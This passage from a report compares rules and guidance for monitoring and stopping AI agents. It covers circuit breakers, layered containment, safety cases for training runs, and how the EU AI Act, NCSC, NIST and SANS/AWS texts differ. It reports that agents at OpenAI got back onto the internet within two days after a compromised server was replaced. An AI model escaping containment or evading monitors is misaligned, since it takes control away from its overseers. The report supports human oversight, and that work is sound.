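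If an agent crosses a set threshold, the authors want an automatic "circuit breaker" to suspend it without waiting for a person. They then want containment to work on four layers at once: credentials and sessions, outgoing connections, tools, and data access. The NCSC is more cautious about automated defence in general. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, accepts that defenders who copy attackers' use of agents risk breaking things. It also reports that the NCSC advises automating the lowest-risk actions first, often ones that only advise a person. An organisation could follow both by letting the circuit breaker suspend an agent whose work can wait, while a person decides whether to isolate a server that customers depend on.

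### Evidence before a run starts

Most of these demands concern agents already in use. In September 2026, however, OpenAI proposed making safety cases a condition for continuing training runs. Developers would have to justify their monitoring and containment before continuing. Safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used, are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

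For a training run in which agents use tools, the main claim might be that the run will not harm anyone outside the company. This illustration shows how the claim could depend on evidence about containment:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason not to start |
|---|---|---|
| The agents cannot reach the internet | Staff try every known route from inside the sandbox | One attempt succeeds |
| The monitor would detect an escape within ten minutes | Staff plant escapes of several kinds in test runs | The monitor misses one kind |
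| Staff can stop every agent within 30 minutes | Staff hold timed drills, including one on a weekend | A drill takes two hours |

A slow drill is a disappointing result, but it doesn't require the developer to change anything unless there is a safety case. The result then removes part of the argument for running the agents, so the developer has to improve its containment or choose a less dangerous run.

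The evidence behind a safety case can become outdated within days. After OpenAI replaced its compromised server in July 2026, the agents' first attempts to get out failed, but they were back on the internet within two days. A safety case written in between could have cited the failed attempts as proof that the repair worked. A developer would have to keep testing the safety case's claims during the run and stop the run if a claim fails. Someone other than the team that wants the run to continue should probably judge whether a claim has failed.

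### The main texts compared

This table covers the texts with the most detailed provisions. "Response deadline" includes deadlines for stopping an agent and for reporting an incident.

| Text | Binding? | Logs | Identity | Live monitoring | Stop capability | Response deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic; kept for at least six months | No separate agent identity required | Human oversight while the system is in use | Stop button or similar, ending in a safe state | Reports within 2, 10 or 15 days; none for stopping |
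| NCSC advice, August 2026 | No | Transcripts, access logs and network traffic, protected from changes | One for each agent, with short-lived credentials | Near real time | Halt the agent and cut its network and model connections | Immediate halt |
| NIST monitoring report, March 2026 | No | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | None |
| SANS and AWS guidance, September 2026 | No | Every prompt, tool call and response, in storage nobody can alter | Access no wider than that of the user the agent acts for | Rules tuned after at least 30 days of baseline data | Automatic suspension and containment on four layers | No fixed limit; exposure counted in minutes |
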